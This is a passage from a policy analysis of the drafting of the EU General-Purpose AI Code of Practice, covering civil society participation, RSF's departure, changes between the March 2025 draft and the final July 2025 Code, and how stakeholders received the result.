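Their allies did have an indirect answer, which was to weaken the companies' threat not to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati pointed out that the Commission could adopt the Code, perhaps in a stricter version, without any company's signature. Caroli and Uuk added that a company making the threat would mostly hurt itself, because regulators would trust it less. If the Commission had believed this, the chairs would have had less reason to give way to companies, and rights groups less need for a threat of their own. But this would work only if the Commission was willing to do without the signatures, and Nemitz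 and Oueslati themselves complained that some in the EU were measuring the Code's success by them.

They also warned of "significant damage" to civic engagement if the preferences of a few companies overrode the work of all the other participants. That suggests refusing to take part next time would be a more believable threat. The Commission will probably want civil society's help again when it revises the Code, and a group can stay away much more easily before it has put months of work into a new draft.

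## What happened to the Code and what it says for each position

After RSF left on 2 April 2025, the chairs worked on the text for three more months without publishing another draft. Torchio and Goodger (2025) report in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* that experts in the working groups found the Commission open at first but much less so from about the third draft. When a news report in late May suggested that the Commission might pause the AI Act altogether, participants had little information with which to assess it. It later emerged that the Commission had considered a pause only in case the technical standards ran into problems.

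In May the campaign groups behind the lobbying investigation also complained to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. According to Kroet, the complaint concerned two of the three consultants, Wavestone and Intellera. The Commission's tender had excluded bidders with conflicting interests that could harm their work. Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, the year the drafting began, and Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. In a 2020 case, the Ombudsman had warned against giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned.

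No outcome of this complaint is publicly known. The current Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, later listed three open inquiries on AI, none about the consultants, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. The conflict-of-interest charge therefore remains unproven, and nobody has officially cleared the Commission of it.

### How the final text differs from the third draft

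The chairs published the final Code on 10 July in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) no longer divides risks into two tiers. A provider must now always include four "specified systemic risks" among those it identifies, the same four as in the third draft's upper tier. It must also list other risks that might be systemic, examine each one and decide which of them are. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), this list starts from these types of risk: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society.

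| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights | "For potential consideration"; selected only if "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model | One of the types of risk from which every provider compiles "a list of risks that could stem from the model" |
| Child sexual abuse material | "For potential consideration" | An example of a risk that providers must examine to see whether it is systemic |
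| Reliable information | Firm duty only on large-scale manipulation | Firm duty only on manipulation; other harms fall under the general list |
| External evaluation | Outside risk assessment, unless the provider shows that the model is safe enough | Outside model evaluation, unless the model is "similarly safe" to a compliant one or no qualified evaluator can be found |
| Public transparency | Publication where "necessary to effectively enable assessment" and mitigation of risks | Publication of summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risks |
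| Copyright | Six measures, including checks on data obtained from others | Five measures; crawlers must "read and follow instructions" in robots.txt |

The final Code still makes some distinction between systemic risks, although Torchio and Goodger welcomed the new approach because they thought it no longer did. Every provider must assess a risk such as cyberattacks, but may examine discrimination and conclude that it is not systemic. Where the appendix on risks is unclear, signatories must also read it in light of the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". The chairs had relied on those words in March.

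The change still matters. In the earlier example of a model that rates job applicants from one ethnic group lower, the third draft allowed the developer to stop assessing the risk once it had decided that bias was not specific to advanced models. The final Code requires it to consider what is known about its own and similar models, including serious incidents and relevant information from the AI Office, and then analyse the nature and sources of the risk. If it finds the risk systemic, it must work out how the harm could come about, test for it and decide whether the risk is acceptable. A developer can still reach the answer it prefers, but it has to do more work first, and the AI Office has more to question. Torchio and Goodger thought future versions should go further on discrimination.

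RSF got much less. The final Code has no measure dedicated to the reliability of news or other information. A provider could treat a chatbot that misreports events as a risk to fundamental rights, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to receive information. But the provider would have to decide that itself, and RSF had objected to this kind of discretion.

The safety groups kept most of what they had won on external evaluation in March. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the exemption for "similarly safe" models depends on comparable benchmark results and a similar design. Usually only the company that built both models has this information, so the exemption mainly helps a company that releases a close successor to a model it has already had evaluated. External evaluators also seem to have a narrower task, because testing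 a model is only one part of assessing a risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought whistleblower protection was "seemingly stripped back" in the third draft, and Torchio and Goodger found that the final version had removed it. EU law on whistleblowers still applies.

The copyright chapter kept the ban on getting around paywalls but dropped the duty to check data obtained from others. Torchio and Goodger criticised the chapter for covering little beyond web crawling, although companies also train models on what users post on their platforms and on data from connected devices. Companies disliked other parts. In *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Andrews reports that CCIA's Boniface de Champris said the rules on complaints and opt-outs had become worse. The third draft let companies refuse complaints that were "manifestly unfounded or excessive",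 as quoted in ActuIA's *Code of good practices for general purpose AI*.

### The July dispute over publication

The Code nearly lost its public transparency provisions. At the online overview of the final text on 3 July, participants learned that the provisions on publishing safety documents would be removed because the AI Act gave no legal basis for them.

The next day, six organisations and four individual experts protested in a letter to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, other officials and the chairs. The signatories included the European Writers' Council, The Future Society and Karine Caunes, who had all signed the March letter on fundamental rights. The letter, published as the European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* (2025), asked the chairs to restore the wording of either the second or third draft.

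Some of its legal arguments were weak. It relied on Article 95 of the AI Act, which covers voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems, a different instrument. It also cited Article 56, which mentions the documentation of systemic risks but does not require anyone to publish it. Its argument that publication would take little extra work was better. Companies would have to write these documents for the AI Office anyway, and publishing them would let people exposed to the risks look for mistakes. The signatories even suggested a minimal version, in which companies would release the documents only on request.

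The final Code of 10 July contained a duty to publish summaries. Torchio and Goodger list public transparency among the requirements that survived, while a group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) complained of last-minute removals in this area. Both descriptions are fair, since the duty remained in a reduced form.

The letter may have saved the summaries. But the chairs may have meant all along to drop only fuller publication, and the short presentation on 3 July may have given a misleading impression. Six days was little time to reopen a text that companies and the Commission had to accept. Even so, this is the clearest case in which taking part in the drafting was useful, because the participants, who no longer included RSF, heard about a specific change while they could still object.

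Participants had seen only a presentation. The MEPs wrote that most providers had reportedly received the full text, but that Parliament had not been consulted on such significant changes.

### Approval and signatures

The AI Office and the AI Board published assessments finding the Code adequate on 1 August, the day before the rules on general-purpose AI began to apply. One of the chairs counted 26 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) later listed 21, including those four. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright.

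Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code's "over-reach" would hold back advanced AI in Europe, Chatham House reported. Meta's threat had been one reason to fear a much weaker text, yet the Commission went ahead without its signature, and nearly all the other large Western providers signed. This supports Nemitz and Oueslati's view that companies had less leverage than they claimed, but does not prove it, because the chairs' concessions may have won over the other companies.

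### How the two sides received the result

In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), WITNESS, which had stayed in the drafting process, called the final Code "a welcome and more balanced version" than the drafts. It praised the broader approach to systemic risk but thought the drafters had still put companies' interests ahead of requests for stronger rights protections. It was confused about outside evaluation, regretting the lack of a more robust requirement and, a paragraph later, praising the Code for requiring independent testing and third-party audits.

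Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. He also told Andrews that companies had won "important concessions" and so had no excuse for not keeping to the Code. Benifei was among the MEPs who protested about the late removals. He seems to have thought the text better than the one he attacked in March but worse than the one he expected in early July.

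Journalists' and creators' groups rejected the outcome. On 30 July a coalition of creators denied that the Code struck "a fair and workable balance" and called such claims a betrayal of the AI Act's objectives, according to the European Federation of Journalists' *AI* (2025). Part of this anger was about a separate document, the template for summarising training data, which the AI Office wrote itself and published on 24 July. The template asks companies to name only the top 10 percent of the web domains from which they collected data, too few for many authors to find out whether a company has used their work. The federation also criticised the Code itself for giving rightsholders no effective way to enforce their rights.

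These reactions match what each group gained. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a note for the European Parliament, found that civil society and rightsholders acknowledged improvements but were dissatisfied. Rights groups regained part of what the third draft took away, while creators and RSF did not get what they wanted most.

### Whether staying changed the text

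Fundamental rights regained ground after March, as the groups that stayed had hoped, but it is much harder to say who achieved this. The civil society workshop, the AI Act negotiators' letter, the joint letter from 16 signatories, the deadline for comments and RSF's exit all fell between 24 March and 2 April. All of them pushed the chairs in roughly the same direction, so their order cannot show which one mattered.

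The chairs could explain what worked the first time, but their confidentiality declaration binds them until July 2030. The Code should have gone through at least one review by then, so organisations will have to decide whether to take part again without that information.

We can compare what each group asked for with what it got. The final Code largely meets the joint letter's one specific demand, since its types of risk include risks to fundamental rights, with child sexual abuse material as an example. However, providers still decide whether such a risk is systemic. But the negotiators had also demanded protection for fundamental rights, and they were in a stronger position than any campaign group because the Commission would need Parliament's cooperation on later digital laws, even though Parliament had no vote on the Code.

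The joint letter was also public, and an organisation outside the drafting could have signed it. So even if it persuaded the chairs, it shows the value of campaigning more than that of taking part in the process. The detailed written comments would be better evidence for staying, but nobody outside the process can trace them to particular changes. The July letter depended on inside knowledge more clearly than anything else on record, and it may have saved a duty to publish summaries.

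There is less reason to think that RSF's exit changed the text. It came after the negotiators and 16 other signatories had written to Virkkunen, and the final Code contains no new measure on the issue RSF left over. The exit did draw attention from Eunews, which reported it together with the letter of 25 March, and from Corporate Europe Observatory, which mentioned it in its investigation. It may have added to the general pressure on the chairs, but that pressure would very probably have existed without it.

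RSF does not seem to have lost much by leaving either. Creators' organisations that kept working on the text for months longer ended up about as disappointed as RSF.

### What a joint exit might have done

No group of organisations tried leaving the drafting of the Code together, but there is an American precedent. In June 2015, nine privacy and consumer groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, walked out of talks that the US Commerce Department had convened for companies and advocates to agree on voluntary rules for facial recognition. After 16 months, the industry side still would not accept that a company should need a stranger's permission before using the technology to identify them by name on a public street.

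The talks went on without the nine groups. In June 2016 the remaining participants, mainly from industry, produced voluntary recommendations that encouraged companies to tell people about their use of facial recognition but did not require consent. The walkout brought the dispute into the newspapers and made it hard for anyone to present the result as a consensus, but it did not produce the rule the groups had wanted.

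A joint exit in Brussels would have had less formal weight than the American one, because the chairs did not need the participants to agree. It might have had more political effect, because the AI Office and the member states had to judge whether the Code met the requirements of the AI Act, whereas the American recommendations had no law behind them. If all the rights groups had left, officials would have found it harder to call the text adequate without answering their objections. But the chairs would have heard almost only from companies and safety groups in the last three months, and the American case gives little reason to expect concessions to bring the rights groups back.

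### Whether taking part gave the Code legitimacy

The fear that the Commission would use participants as a rubber stamp proved partly justified. On the day of publication, Virkkunen described the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", though some of those stakeholders had asked her days earlier to reverse one of its main changes.

Independent observers also counted the participation in the Code's favour, despite RSF's exit. In August, Chatham House praised a "transparent, inclusive process" and called it a playbook for making decisions about AI democratically, while noting the complaints about access. Torchio and Goodger were more critical of the last months but still concluded that the Commission had mostly managed an inclusive process skilfully.

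Organisations that stayed could still criticise the process. WITNESS welcomed the text and in the same statement condemned the closed-door process with industry. Benifei and his colleagues questioned whether the Commission had respected due process. Such criticism probably harmed the claim of inclusiveness more than one early departure did, because it came from people who knew how the drafting had ended. Neither the criticism nor the departure affected the Code's legal standing, which rested on the formal assessments.

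### What has happened since

The Commission changed some parts of the process for its second code under the AI Act, which covers the labelling of AI-generated content and began drafting in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025), the first workshops brought AI companies and civil society together in the same sessions. The Commission then published the minutes and a list of participants. Participants in the drafting of the first code had complained that they had neither. These changes are improvements, but they do not rule out private meetings between the chairs and companies.

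Six independent experts wrote the labelling code with contributions from more than 180 stakeholders, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. The final version came out in June 2026. WITNESS took part again and sent detailed comments, including a concern that hidden data in a labelled image could reveal personal information. It is unclear whether RSF took part. The code covers part of what RSF had asked for, since it sets out how to label deepfakes, as well as AI-written texts on public-interest matters if no human has reviewed the texts. It does not deal with chatbots that get the news wrong.

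Companies have gained another channel through a taskforce that signatories of the general-purpose AI Code have set up to discuss how to apply it consistently. The AI Office chairs the taskforce. Only providers can sign the Code, so rights groups cannot join the taskforce as members in their own right.

Correcting the text from outside has also proved difficult. In October 2025 the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky complained to the Ombudsman about the Code's rules on energy use (Bertuzzi, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*, 2025). The AI Act requires providers to keep information on the energy their models consume, but the Code seems to excuse them in some circumstances. The Commission had told Lagodinsky that it could only accept or reject the Code as a whole. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 and asked the Commission to justify that position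 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*, 2026). She wanted a first meeting by 20 March (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, 2026).

If the Commission is right, an organisation that misses the drafting cannot get any clause changed until the next review. Torchio and Goodger expect that review by 2027 at the latest. They want the Commission to adopt fixed rules for drafting such codes before then, with more transparency and fairer representation. WITNESS has asked to participate fully in the review and wants each of the three chapters revised separately, so that a small organisation could work only on the one that concerns it. As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not begun a review by late 2026.
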